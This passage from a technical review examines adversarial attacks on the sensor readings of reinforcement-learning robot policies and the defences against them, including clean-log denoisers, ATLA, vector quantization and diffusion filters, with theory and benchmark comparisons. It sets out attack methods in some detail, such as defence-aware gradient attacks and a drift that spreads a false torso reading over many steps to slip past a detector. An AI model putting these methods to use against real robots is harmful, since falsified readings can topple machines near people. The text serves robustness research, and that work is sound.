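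Even when the training data comes from a clean log, engineers still have to attack the finished defence to find out whether it works. This is hard to do without a simulator because a fair test needs many attackers. Zhang and colleagues trained between 100 and 200 adversaries against each policy. Andam and colleagues found that the attacker settings that worked best against one defence often failed against another, so a small fixed set of attackers can make a weak defence look strong. They used 2,328 learned attackers per policy and ran each for 1,000 episodes. Testing six methods this way took about 8,292 processor-hours per simulated robot. If every episode ran its full 1,000 steps, a physical robot working day and night at 50 steps per second would need about a year and a half to test one policy.

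### Attacking a restrained robot

An engineer without a good simulator could still attack the physical robot with safeguards in place. A tether can catch the robot before it hits the floor. A speed limit makes collisions milder, since halving the speed cuts the kinetic energy to a quarter. A safety filter, a program that checks each action before it reaches the motors, can replace dangerous actions with safe ones.

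These precautions limit the damage an attack can do, but they also hide some of its effects. A tethered robot never completes a fall, so the recording ends with a stumble. A false reading that topples a robot running at three metres per second may have no effect at half a metre per second. When a filter overrides the policy's action, the recording shows only what the robot did afterwards, so the engineer doesn't learn what the policy's action would have caused. An adversary trained under these conditions becomes good at disturbing a slow, tethered robot but may do poorly against one running freely.

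Whether this matters depends on what the engineer wants from the data. For training a denoiser, even a short stumble is useful, because it supplies true observations that a recording of steady walking would probably lack. The first half second of each attack might be enough. A restrained test is less suitable for estimating how much harm an attack would do in normal use, because it will tend to understate the harm unless the robot also keeps its speed limit and filter in service.

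The filter also needs accurate sensor readings. If it receives the same falsified readings as the policy, it may let a dangerous action through. A laboratory can avoid this by giving the filter its own sensors, such as ceiling cameras, but a robot working outdoors may not have a separate set.

### What the clean log costs

Recording a clean log also takes robot time. A physical robot running at 50 steps per second, rather than the simulated walker's 125, would need about 56 hours to record a log as long as the one Xiong and colleagues used for the walker. Their hopper and half-cheetah logs were the same length, while their ant and humanoid logs were longer and would take about 111 hours each. At eight hours a day, that is about seven days for each shorter log and 14 for each longer one.

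This is no less than the robot time that ATLA needs. The table gives the number of steps, with the hours at 50 steps per second in brackets:

| | Hopper, walker or half-cheetah | Ant | Under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO training | 2 million (11) | 10 million (56) | No |
| ATLA, by the count of Zhang and colleagues | 5 million (28) | 10 million (56) | Yes |
| ATLA, by the count of Nakanishi and colleagues | 10 million (56) | 20 million (111) | Yes |
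| Clean log of Xiong and colleagues | 10 million (56) | 20 million (111) | No |

The clean log is 10 million steps long, while ATLA's whole training takes 5 or 10 million, depending on which count is used. Offline generation also requires a finished policy, whereas ATLA starts from an untrained one. A walker that learned on hardware with PPO and then recorded the log would take about 12 million steps in total. Offline generation therefore makes training safer but not necessarily shorter.

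Still, an hour of clean operation is much cheaper than an hour under attack. A well-trained robot rarely falls, so one person can watch several at once. Ten robots could record the smaller log in under six hours. Storage is a minor expense. At four bytes per number, the walker's log would take about 0.7 gigabytes and the humanoid's about 30, though camera recordings would be far larger.

A much shorter log might be enough. Xiong and colleagues don't report how their defence performs with less data, and they had little reason to use less because a simulator could produce as much as they wanted. A walker on flat ground repeats nearly the same stride thousands of times, so an hour or two of recording might train the denoiser almost as well as 56 hours, and recording more of the same walk would add few new situations.

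## What theory says a log of normal operation leaves out

Even a long recording of normal walking contains few stumbles and hardly any falls. Whether a defence needs to train on stumbles depends on how an attacked robot loses reward. Two theorems bound the total loss, but too loosely to guarantee much in practice. A more basic result, the performance-difference lemma, shows where the loss occurs and why a recording of normal walking may not include it.

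### Two limits on the lost reward

The limit Zhang and colleagues proved depends on how much a false reading can change the policy's action probabilities. They measure this change by the total variation distance, D_TV, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If a car's policy brakes with probability 0.30 on the true reading and 0.32 on the false one, and otherwise accelerates, the distance is 0.02.

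Let V(s) be the discounted reward that the policy expects from state s without an attack, and V_ν(s) the reward it expects under the most harmful attack. The theorem is

max [V(s) − V_ν(s)] ≤ α · max D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · R_max

where R_max is the size of the largest reward possible in one step. The maximum on the left is over all states s. The one on the right is over all states s and all false observations ŝ in B(s).

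Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with an example that has three states and two actions, where the right action earns 1 point per step. With γ = 0.99, the best policy earns 100 points without an attack. It earns nothing under attack, because the adversary can always report a state in which the other action would be right. A policy that picks its actions at random earns 50 points in both cases. False readings can't change its action probabilities, so the distance and the loss are both 0.

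Xiong and colleagues extended this result to a policy protected by a denoiser. Their theorem replaces the change in the policy's actions with the denoiser's error:

max [V(o) − V_ν(o)] ≤ β · max ‖den(ô) − o‖₂

The proof makes two assumptions about the policy. The first is that it is Lipschitz continuous, which means that there is a number L such that moving the observation by a distance e never moves the average action by more than L·e. For the policy a = 4x + y in the earlier worked example, L is √17, or about 4.1. The second is that the policy adds Gaussian noise to its actions, with the same variance in every state. The argument then has three steps:

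1. A denoiser error of size e moves the average action by at most L·e.
2. For two Gaussians with the same variance, this limits the KL divergence between the action distributions to (L·e)²/2σ², where σ is the smallest standard deviation of the noise.
3. Pinsker's inequality, D_TV ≤ √(KL/2), turns this into a total variation distance of at most L·e/2σ. The theorem of Zhang and colleagues then applies.

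Xiong and colleagues leave some constants in β unspecified, but these steps give β = αL/2σ. They describe β as independent of the policy, although L is a property of the policy. Luu and colleagues proved nearly the same result for any transformation of the observation, and also described their constant as independent of the policy. The dependence on L matters because L can be very large, even though most neural networks are Lipschitz continuous.

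The theorem also doesn't fully match the actual defence. A TD3 policy adds no noise when it runs, so σ is zero and β is infinite. Xiong and colleagues suggest adding Gaussian noise to its actions, but the theorem then applies to the noisy policy rather than the one on the robot. The theorem also assumes the denoiser uses only the current observation, whereas their denoiser also has a memory of earlier observations. Finally, the theorem leaves out the detector, even though the denoiser's accuracy doesn't matter when the detector misses an attack.

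### The size of the constant

With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 times R_max. A robot that earned R_max at every step forever would collect a discounted total of only 100 times R_max, which is also the most it could lose if rewards are never negative. The theorem therefore adds information only when the distance is below 100/19,802, or about 0.005.

| Discount factor γ | α, in units of R_max | Largest possible return, in units of R_max | Distance below which the theorem is informative |
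|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 182 | 10 | 0.055 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,998,002 | 1,000 | 0.0005 |

For a robot with one motor, a distance of 0.005 allows a false reading to move the average action by only about 1.3% of the noise's standard deviation. The published α is 1% too small, which has no practical importance. Deriving the limit directly from the performance-difference lemma gives 2R_max/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 R_max at γ = 0.99.

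The version for denoisers is no more informative. In tests with the policy-difference attack, the denoiser that Xiong and colleagues built for the PPO walker had an average error of 0.041 per reading. Over 17 readings, this amounts to a distance ‖den(ô) − o‖₂ of at least 0.17. If L is 1 and σ is 0.5, values that favour the defence, the theorem limits the loss to about 3,350 times R_max, which is more than 30 times the reward the robot could earn. This limit is too loose to show whether the defence works well.

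The constant is large because the theorem has to cover robots that can't recover from a mistake. Suppose a walker earns 1 point per step while upright and nothing after a fall, and each false reading adds a 0.1% chance of an action that topples it. Its expected reward drops from 100 to about 91, a loss of 9.1. The theorem allows a loss of 19.8, roughly twice as much. The same limit would be far too pessimistic for a robot that usually regains its balance, because the formula has no term for recovery.

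Early mistakes cost more than late ones because they affect more of the episode. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026), which is about dialogue systems, gives a limit for episodes of fixed length H without discounting:

loss ≤ R_max · Σ (H − i) δᵢ

where δᵢ is the difference between the two policies' choices at step i, and i runs from 0 to H − 1. If δ is the same at every step, the sum is δH(H + 1)/2, so doubling the length of the episode roughly quadruples the limit. For the walker's 1,000 steps, it is 500,500 · δ · R_max, while the most the robot could earn is 1,000 · R_max.

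### Worst cases and averages

Both theorems about observation attacks use the largest change or error in any state, but training lowers an average over recorded states. Zhang and colleagues openly replaced the maximum with a sum over the states in sampled runs when they turned their theorem into a training penalty, because the sum is easier to minimize. Xiong and colleagues likewise train their denoiser on its average loss over the dataset.

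A denoiser can have a low average error and still make large errors on a few observations. Suppose its average error is 0.01 over 10 million logged observations, but its error is 1 on 100 of them. Those 100 observations contribute only 0.00001 to the average, so correcting them would hardly lower the training loss. An attacker who chooses when to attack can wait for one of them. States missing from the log contribute nothing to the average, however large the denoiser's error on them would be.

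Even for a logged observation, a gradient search may not find the worst false reading. Zhang and colleagues also used convex relaxation, which replaces the network's nonlinear parts with simpler bounds to calculate an upper limit on how much any reading within the budget can change the action. The calculation takes only a few times as long as running the network. An engineer could calculate this limit for every observation in a clean log, but it wouldn't cover states missing from the log.

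### Where an attacked robot loses its reward

The performance-difference lemma compares two policies in the same environment. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it. It uses the advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better or worse the action is than what the policy would normally do in that state. Applied to an attacked robot, it becomes

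V(s₀) − V_ν(s₀) = −1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)], with s from d_ν and a from π(· | ν(s))

where s₀ is the starting state and d_ν is the distribution of states that the robot visits under attack, with later steps counting for less. The lemma applies because a policy and a fixed adversary together act like a single new policy, which chooses from π(· | ν(s)) when the true state is s.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. An action's advantage is the expected value of r + γV(s′) − V(s), where r is the reward and s′ the next state. In the discounted sum of these terms along an attacked run, each γV(s′) cancels the −V(s) of the following step, leaving the run's total discounted reward minus V(s₀). The result is exact and, as *Action Shaping* (2026) notes, doesn't require the policies to be smooth.

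We can check this against the walker that can't get up again. When the walker is upright, toppling has an advantage of −100 because it forfeits the whole expected reward. The attack causes toppling with probability 0.001, and the walker is upright for about 91% of the discounted time. The loss is therefore 100 × 0.91 × 0.001 × 100, or 9.1 points, as before.

The lemma averages over the states that the robot visits under attack, while a clean log contains the states it visits without one. *Muesli* (2021) describes a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where performance can fall if an updated policy spends more time in a state on which it hasn't trained. When the robot's policy is frozen, the denoiser is the part that hasn't trained on such states.

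Suppose a defence works on 99.9% of steps during normal walking, and each failure makes the robot stumble. The chance of at least one stumble in 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. The robot is then off balance, possibly in a state where the denoiser never trained, and the attack continues. What happens next depends on how well the denoiser works there:

| Stumbles that end in a fall | Chance of a fall in 1,000 steps |
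|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 2 | 39% |

The numbers are invented and exclude the time spent stumbling. Both defences would score the same in a test on logged observations, although one robot falls about 40 times as often as the other.

There is a possible objection to this argument. The lemma also works with the two policies swapped:

V(s₀) − V_ν(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_ν(s, a)], with s from d and a from π(· | s)

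Now the average is over d, the distribution of states visited without an attack, and a clean log contains those states. But the advantage A_ν measures how much the correct action is worth if the attack resumes at the next step. That depends on how the robot would perform in the states the attack leads to, so the log now lacks information needed to calculate the advantage.

An engineer can avoid estimating A_ν by assuming its worst possible value. The loss is then at most 2R_max/(1 − γ)² times the average change in the policy's actions over normally visited states. Zhang and colleagues' proof uses an average of this kind, then replaces it with the maximum over all states. A clean log can therefore support a guarantee in principle, but at γ = 0.99 the guarantee is informative only if the average change is below 0.005.

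The guarantee is possible because a robot that rarely makes mistakes in familiar states rarely leaves them. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), the source of the tools in Zhang and colleagues' proof, uses the average difference between two policies to bound the difference between the states they visit. At γ = 0.99, the total variation distance between the two state distributions is at most 99 times that average. If an attack changes the policy's actions by 0.1% on average, at least 90% of the attacked robot's state distribution overlaps the normal one. If the change is 1%, the overlap could be as little as 1%. A clean log is therefore most useful for a defence that already works almost perfectly on it.

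### Recording stumbles without an attack

An engineer can add unusual states to the training data without attacking the robot. But blending neighbouring recorded states, as Gao and colleagues do, is unlikely to help, because a state between two normal strides seldom resembles a fall.

The easiest source to obtain is a replay buffer like the one Luu and colleagues used. It may contain stumbles, but the poor behaviour behind them matters much more to a new policy learning from the log than to a denoiser, which learns only from the observations. In *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Data Augmentation*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained simulated walkers on logs of different quality. On a scale where 100 is expert behaviour, their method scored 119 with an expert's log, 78 with a mixed log from a policy still in training and 22 with a log of random actions.

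A replay buffer still may not contain the kind of stumbles an attack causes, because a robot that is still learning to walk tends to fall soon after starting, whereas an attack can trip a skilled robot at full speed. A detector that also trains on the buffer's stumbles may accept them as normal and miss some attacks, but one that trains only on steady walking will probably raise an alarm at every genuine stumble. The second option seems safer as long as the denoiser has trained on stumbles, because the denoiser can then leave the true readings mostly unchanged.

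Another option is to add random noise to the motor commands while recording the log, so that the robot wobbles and recovers. The log then captures real physics, with no error from a simulator or learned model. However, random noise rarely puts a robot in the states an attacker would. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, random changes to the observations within the attack budget lowered the PPO walker's score only from 4,620 to 4,480, while the attack with a smoothed critic lowered it to 914.

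One reason is that random errors tend to cancel out. If each step pushes the torso one unit forwards or backwards at random, the typical distance after 20 steps is √20, or about 4.5 units. An attacker who always pushes forwards moves it 20 units, and random pushes have about a one-in-a-million chance of doing the same. If each random push lasted 20 steps, the torso would move 20 units forwards half the time. But the robot would also fall more often, so random pushes would lose much of their safety advantage over an attack.

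A learned model of the physics avoids this danger because the robot falls only in simulation. Cao and colleagues' method, MORAL, trains 100 neural networks on a fixed log. Each network predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action. At every step, MORAL draws ten candidate next states from these networks and continues from the second worst, so the policy practises in a pessimistic version of the environment. Always continuing from the worst gave poorer results. MORAL's average score over 12 datasets was 80.0, compared with 32.7 without the adversarial selection.

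MORAL's adversary changes what happens to the robot but leaves its observations accurate, and Cao and colleagues report no tests with false readings. An engineer could adapt the idea by falsifying the observation at each step, giving it to the policy, and letting the networks predict the result. This would produce stumbles caused by attacks, and it could also train an adversary without moving a robot.

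Such a model is still unreliable outside its data, as Nakanishi and colleagues warned. MORAL reduces the harm by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the largest variance any of the networks predicts. Without the penalty, the average score fell from 80.0 to 72.7. The penalty encourages the policy to stay in familiar states, which is sensible for a robot learning a task. But a defence needs data from unfamiliar states, and the penalty would steer the simulated robot away from them. Cao and colleagues name generalization as a key limitation of their method.

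Model errors also build up over time. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) extends the performance-difference lemma to cases where the physics differs as well as the policy, by adding a term for the gap between the states reached at each step. If a learned model's predictions are off by 1% per step in total variation distance, that gap can grow to about 10% after ten steps. With γ = 0.99, the resulting bound on the error in predicted total reward is 198 times R_max, about twice the maximum possible total reward.

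Short simulated runs are more trustworthy. If the model has a 1% chance per step of making a badly wrong prediction, a run of ten steps avoids one about 90% of the time, compared with 37% for a run of 100 steps. But ten steps of the walker last only 0.08 seconds, which is long enough for a stumble to start but not for a fall. The engineer could get the runs closer to a fall by starting them from stumbles in a replay buffer. The buffer would also give the networks some real falls to learn from.

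## Simulated tests with the policy held fixed

To test whether the stumbles missing from a clean log matter, researchers can attack a defended robot in simulation and measure how much reward it keeps. Two groups did this with denoisers trained on data generated offline. Both found that the denoisers helped against attacks that didn't take them into account, but the groups reached different conclusions about attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

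### Four attacks on ten policies

Xiong and colleagues defended ten policies, one trained with TD3 and one with PPO for each of five simulated robots. They took the TD3 policies from a public collection and trained the PPO policies themselves. They trained their denoisers on the policy-difference and critic attacks, then tested them against those two attacks, a learned adversary and the enchanting attack. All four attacks targeted the policy without accounting for the defence.

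Each cell gives the reward under attack without the defence, then with it:

| Robot and policy | Policy-difference attack | Critic attack | Learned adversary | Enchanting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 390 / 2,219 | 960 / 3,328 | 267 / 2,814 | 1,629 / 3,287 |
| Hopper, PPO | 271 / 2,615 | 700 / 3,569 | 247 / 3,068 | 217 / 2,751 |
| Walker, TD3 | 751 / 4,005 | 478 / 4,329 | 187 / 4,772 | 762 / 4,538 |
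| Walker, PPO | 241 / 1,785 | 3,510 / 4,737 | −38 / 1,393 | 1,582 / 1,741 |
| Half-cheetah, TD3 | 1,770 / 8,946 | 1,603 / 8,471 | 1,017 / 8,174 | 1,802 / 8,838 |
| Half-cheetah, PPO | 1,072 / 6,115 | 1,665 / 4,218 | 833 / 3,765 | 274 / 4,477 |
| Ant, TD3 | 603 / 3,516 | −46 / 2,137 | −893 / 2,809 | 522 / 4,729 |
| Ant, PPO | −351 / 5,404 | −157 / 1,042 | 558 / 4,574 | 196 / 5,497 |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 431 / 4,849 | 454 / 4,042 | 585 / 5,130 | 420 / 5,125 |
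| Humanoid, PPO | 531 / 3,161 | 406 / 3,508 | 415 / 3,630 | 396 / 1,695 |

The defence raised the reward in all 40 cases, usually by a large factor. The TD3 walker scored 4,772 against the learned adversary, about as much as it earned with no attack, so it can't have fallen often. The gaps in a clean log evidently did little harm in that case. The defence added only 159 points to the PPO walker's reward against the enchanting attack. The PPO ant reached just 1,042 against the critic attack, even though its denoiser had trained on that attack.

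Without an attack, the defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their original reward. The detectors were right about at least 95% of normal observations, so the denoiser seldom interfered. Under attack, they missed fewer than 4% of the false readings. The PPO hopper's detector was the most prone to false alarms. Under the policy-difference attack it missed almost nothing but had an F1 score of 0.82, which implies that about 30% of its alarms were false. (The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine.)

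Small differences in the table may be due to chance. The defended PPO walker scored 3,980 with no attack and 4,737 under the critic attack. The attack is unlikely to have caused this 19% increase, and Xiong and colleagues do not report the spread between episodes or training runs.

### Attacks missing from the training data

The denoisers worked about as well against the two new attacks as against the two familiar ones. The average defended reward was higher against the new attacks for four of the five TD3 policies and one of the five PPO policies, and lower for the other five policies.

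Xiong and colleagues attribute this transfer to the denoiser's errors being similar in size under all four attacks. The attacks also had the same budget, so each could move a reading only within the same small range around its true value. A denoiser that has learned what normal walking looks like can move a reading back towards it without needing to identify the attack.

Average error still predicts reward poorly. Under the policy-difference attack, the average error per reading ranged from 0.022 to 0.057, or 15% to 41% of the attack budget. The two ant denoisers had the smallest errors, yet the ant policies did worse against the critic attack than any other defended policy of their type. An average over the ant's 111 readings can hide large errors in the few that most affect how the policy moves its legs.

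Transfer to a very different attack is less certain. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested controllers that had trained on false observations. On a simulated driving task, this training cut the safety cost under random perturbations from 48 to between 0.1 and 15. A new attack still raised the safety cost of the trained controllers to between 65 and 72, compared with 97 for an undefended controller. The trained controllers had no denoiser, but the result suggests that a defence should not be judged only by attacks similar to those in its training data.

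### The comparison with ATLA

Xiong and colleagues also tested ATLA, the online method that trains the policy and a learned adversary in turns. The table gives the average reward over the four attacks, followed by the lowest of the four:

| Robot | ATLA | Denoiser with PPO | Denoiser with TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,192 / 1,761 | 3,001 / 2,615 | 2,912 / 2,219 |
| Walker | 1,988 / 1,430 | 2,414 / 1,393 | 4,411 / 4,005 |
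| Half-cheetah | 5,104 / 4,617 | 4,644 / 3,765 | 8,607 / 8,174 |
| Ant | 4,310 / 3,765 | 4,129 / 1,042 | 3,298 / 2,137 |
| Humanoid | 3,311 / 2,719 | 2,999 / 1,695 | 4,786 / 4,042 |

They report that in ten comparisons, their defence had the higher average in six and the higher minimum in five. They call this surprising because their method never samples observations under attack.

However, there are only five ATLA policies, and each appears in two comparisons. Zhang and colleagues trained them with PPO, so the PPO column is the like-for-like comparison. In that column, the defence has the higher average for two of the five robots and the higher minimum for only one, the hopper.

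Part of the TD3 advantage comes from better original policies. The defended TD3 half-cheetah earned 8,935 without an attack, compared with 6,294 for the ATLA half-cheetah, so it could lose a quarter of its reward and still earn more. The TD3 policies also kept a larger share of their unattacked reward under the worst attack than the ATLA policies did, on every robot except the ant. The defence seems to suit TD3 policies better than PPO ones, possibly because the PPO policies needed separately fitted critics, which may have produced weaker training examples.

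Another problem with the walker comparison is that Xiong and colleagues raised the attack budget from Zhang and colleagues' 0.05 to 0.1 without saying whether they retrained the ATLA walker for it. If they didn't, ATLA faced attacks with twice the budget it had trained against. The walker was one of the two PPO comparisons that ATLA lost on average reward.

Without an attack, ATLA's half-cheetah scored 6,294, lower than the defended PPO half-cheetah's 7,634. Xiong and colleagues write that ATLA did worse than their defence in normal operation on every benchmark, but their figures show one trivial exception, the hopper, where ATLA scored 3,220 and the defended PPO policy scored 3,201.

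### A simpler denoiser against informed attackers

Luu and colleagues trained policies for their five simulated robots with SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns a critic alongside the policy, as TD3 does. They used the policy-difference attack, the critic attack, a version of the critic attack with a smoothed critic, and PA-AD, the learned attacker used in PA-ATLA. They ran each attack both with an attacker that knew the policy but ignored the denoiser and with one that attacked the denoiser and the policy as a single network.

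The ant is the most striking case. Its average reward was 2,136.8 with no defence. The variational denoiser raised this to 3,059.5 when the attackers ignored it, but only to 2,182.3 when they knew about it, so 95% of the benefit disappeared.

These averages also include episodes with no attack and episodes with random noise, in which the denoiser makes the ant slightly worse. It lowered the unattacked reward from 6,859 to 5,957, for instance. Averaging only the four deliberate attacks gives a less extreme result:

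| Robot | No defence | Denoiser, attacker ignores it | Denoiser, attacker knows it | Vector quantization, attacker knows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 81 | 1,842 | 526 | 4,409 |
| Hopper | 1,313 | 1,663 | 1,463 | 2,664 |
| Walker | 3,215 | 4,125 | 3,923 | 5,237 |
| Inverted pendulum | 413 | 641 | 212 | 696 |
| Reacher | −26.2 | −14.6 | −17.0 | −15.5 |

Against informed attackers, the denoiser kept about 25% of its benefit on the ant, 43% on the hopper, and close to 80% on the walker and the reacher. The walker's figure is uncertain because the standard deviation between its runs was as much as 1,500 points.

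On the pendulum, the policy did worse with the denoiser than with no defence. This can happen because the attack budget limits the error in the denoiser's input but not in its output. Without the denoiser, the policy's readings are wrong by at most 0.3. If an attacker finds a direction in which the denoiser triples any change, the error can reach 0.9.

The comparison with online training is also mixed. Luu and colleagues tested PA-ATLA policies on three of the robots, leaving out the critic attack because PA-ATLA has no critic. Over the other three attacks, PA-ATLA averaged 4,146 on the ant, compared with 413 for the variational denoiser with informed attackers. On the hopper, the figures were 2,889 and 1,329. The denoiser did better on the walker, with 3,980 compared with 3,413, although its SAC walker was also much faster to begin with.

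### Vector quantization

The best defence that Luu and colleagues tested was vector quantization, which replaces each observation with the nearest entry in a codebook of typical observations. Their codebooks had between 100,000 and 500,000 entries. This method doesn't try to recover the true observation, but a slightly false reading often has the same nearest entry as the true one, in which case the attack has no effect. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that image filters more often smooth an attack into a consistent, less harmful change than restore the original image.

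With informed attackers, the quantized ant still averaged a reward of 4,409, only 8% less than without an attack. But its unattacked reward was 30% below the ordinary ant's, because quantization discards detail. The walker's unattacked reward was 13% lower for the same reason.

Quantization requires no attacked runs or adversarial examples. However, Luu and colleagues trained their policies with the codebook from the start, so their results don't apply to a finished policy that can't be changed. Training the quantized ant policy took 10.5 hours per million steps, twice as long as usual, while training a denoiser for an existing policy took 15 to 20 minutes.

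It may also be less robust than it appears. Small changes to an observation usually leave the nearest entry unchanged, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide an attack. Luu and colleagues handle this in training by calculating gradients as if the codebook weren't there, and their informed attackers presumably did the same. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reports that this shortcut works well against image filters that barely change their input and poorly against those that change it a lot. All four deliberate attacks used gradients to find the false reading, so a learned adversary that outputs it directly, like the one in ATLA, would be a stricter test.

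### Why the detector and denoiser seem to survive

Xiong and colleagues also ran defence-aware attacks. The largest drop in reward compared with the ordinary version of the same attack was only 28%, for the policy-difference attack on the TD3 ant. Using the lower of the two results for every attack leaves all the counts in the ATLA comparison unchanged.

But in 23 of the 40 cases, the reward went up when the attacker knew about the defence. A competent informed attacker should never do worse than an uninformed one, since it can always use the uninformed attack. For the TD3 hopper, the reward under the defence-aware policy-difference attack was about 3,617, which is 63% higher than under the ordinary attack and slightly higher than the 3,506 the hopper earned with no attack. Chance may explain some of the smaller increases, but this attack plainly failed.

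Xiong and colleagues suggest two reasons. The defence involves random sampling, which makes it hard to attack, and the attacker has to fool the detector and the policy at once. The second difficulty is real, but the design of their attack made it worse. The attack looked for a false observation ô that would both avoid an alarm and produce a harmful action after denoising, π(den(ô)). But when the detector raises no alarm, the policy acts on ô directly, so the attack was optimized through a denoiser that wasn't in use. A stronger attacker would search separately for the most harmful observation that avoids an alarm and the most harmful observation after denoising, then use the more harmful of the two.

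There is also a contradiction about how the attack treated the detector. The main text of the paper has the attacker reduce the detector's reconstruction error, which is the right way to avoid an alarm. The appendix instead has it maximize ‖det(ô) − o‖∞, the distance between the detector's output and the true observation o. Since ô is within ε of o,

‖det(ô) − ô‖∞ ≥ ‖det(ô) − o‖∞ − ε

and the left side is the quantity that triggers the alarm. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker that raised the appendix's term to 0.4 would guarantee a reconstruction error of at least 0.3. All three of the gradient attacks in the appendix have this sign, so it doesn't look like a slip in a single formula. If the code followed the appendix, the attacks were setting off the detector on purpose.

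The learned adversary avoids this problem because it trained against the whole defence. It lowered the reward by at most 16% compared with its uninformed version. This is probably the best evidence that the defence is robust, but it isn't conclusive. The adversary receives only the current observation, not what the detector and denoiser have in memory. Learned adversaries also depend heavily on their settings, as Andam and colleagues found, and Xiong and colleagues don't say how many settings they tried.

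### Comparing the two defences

The two sets of results are closer than they first appear. Xiong and colleagues measure the percentage of defended reward lost to informed attackers. By that measure, the denoiser of Luu and colleagues lost 5% on the walker and 12% on the hopper, and the reacher's score became 16% worse. All three are within the 28% limit. The large losses were 71% on the ant and 67% on the pendulum.

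Only the ant appears in both studies with such a large loss in one of them, and both used a budget of 0.15 for it. A common measure is the recovery score from *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for robots that act on camera images:

recovery = (defended reward − undefended reward) / (unattacked reward − undefended reward)

where the first two rewards are under attack. A score of 0 means that the defence did nothing and 1 means that it restored normal performance. The detector and denoiser recovered 56% for the TD3 ant against uninformed attackers and 45% against informed ones. The simpler denoiser recovered 26% and 7%. It was therefore the weaker defence even before anyone tried to get around it.

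One likely reason is the timing of the attacks. Luu and colleagues falsified every observation, while Xiong and colleagues attacked only at vulnerable moments and tuned the timing to do the most damage with the fewest attacks. Between attacks, their denoiser receives true readings that update its memory. A well-defended robot also gets into fewer of the vulnerable positions that trigger an attack, so it may face fewer attacks than an undefended one. Xiong and colleagues don't report how many it faced.

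The denoiser's memory probably helps too, but an attacker can exploit it. *ARB4WM* tested four agents that keep a running internal estimate of their situation. Attacks that corrupted this estimate could do as much damage as attacks on the action itself, and early attacks were especially harmful. None of the gradient attacks on the detector and denoiser were designed to corrupt their memory over several steps.

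How each denoiser was trained may matter even more. Xiong and colleagues used a robustness regularizer, which trained their denoiser against something close to a defence-aware attack. Luu and colleagues trained theirs only on attacks against the policy alone, and adding the denoiser makes those attacks out of date.

Randomness is a weaker explanation. The variational denoiser of Luu and colleagues was also random, but its training put little weight on the randomness. Against informed attackers, it did slightly better than their non-random version on the ant and worse on the pendulum. An attacker can also average the gradient over several random samples. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested image filters for software agents that read web pages. A filter that added random noise kept 39.6% accuracy against attackers who ignored it, but only 12.1% against attackers who knew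 about it and averaged over just two samples per step. Xiong and colleagues do not describe any such averaging.

The detector has better support. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tested a similar detect-then-clean defence against an attack that averaged over random runs of the whole pipeline, including the detector. On one speech model, the defence still had the lowest combined error, 14.2%, compared with 15.8% for the best simple filter. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested a detector for a robot arm controlled from camera images. When the attacker had to leave the robot's appearance in the image mostly unchanged, the attack became about as harmless as a patch of random noise.

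Nobody has tested the parts of the detector-and-denoiser defence separately. A useful experiment would attack the robot at every step, force the alarm to stay on and average the gradients over many samples. If the defended ant still recovered about 45%, the denoiser would be responsible, but a drop to 7% would make the detector or the weak attacks the more likely explanation for the earlier result.

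### Newer filters for control policies

Several recent filters use no adversarial examples. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (2025) uses the simplest, a small autoencoder trained to reproduce clean observations. It averages the autoencoder's output with those of two other filters, one that adds random noise and one that keeps only the main patterns of variation in the data.

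To train a diffusion model, an engineer adds Gaussian noise to clean observations in many small steps, and a network learns to predict the noise so that it can be removed. The training data therefore does not depend on an attack or a policy. DMBP, a filter of this type for robot policies, learns from unperturbed public logs. According to *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025), DMBP has proved robust to random noise and to both the policy-difference and critic attacks.

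That paper also found practical difficulties with DMBP. A straightforward version needed the true state at the start of each episode and performed poorly in the paper's tests, where the sensors had an unknown constant error. DMBP also needs the noise strength as an input. The researchers tried several settings during the tests and reported the best results, but a robot facing an unknown attacker couldn't choose its setting this way.

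Informed attackers have had more success against diffusion filters. Sun and colleagues assumed an attacker with access to the policy and every defence, and report that their image attack broke both DMBP and a related filter, DP-DQN. The attack isn't limited by an ε-budget, so it doesn't show that these filters fail against small changes, and they write that the filters withstand the usual bounded attacks. Their attacker also learned from clean data. It used a diffusion model to generate false images that fit the preceding ones, and an autoencoder to keep them realistic.

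The same idea could work against a detector that relies on memory, even within a small budget. A sudden jump of 0.1 radians in the walker's reported torso angle would look suspicious, but an attacker could spread it over 125 steps, or one second, by adding 0.0008 radians per step. The torso would then appear to rotate only 0.1 radians per second faster. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker could add the same amount to the reported rotation speed, so the two readings would agree.

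Tests with informed attackers are rare partly because they take a lot of computing time. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion filter for images took two days on two high-end graphics processors. The *ARB4WM* benchmark tested simpler filters (image compression, smoothing and added noise) on 20 simulated control tasks, and found that they gave only limited recovery when the attacker took them into account.

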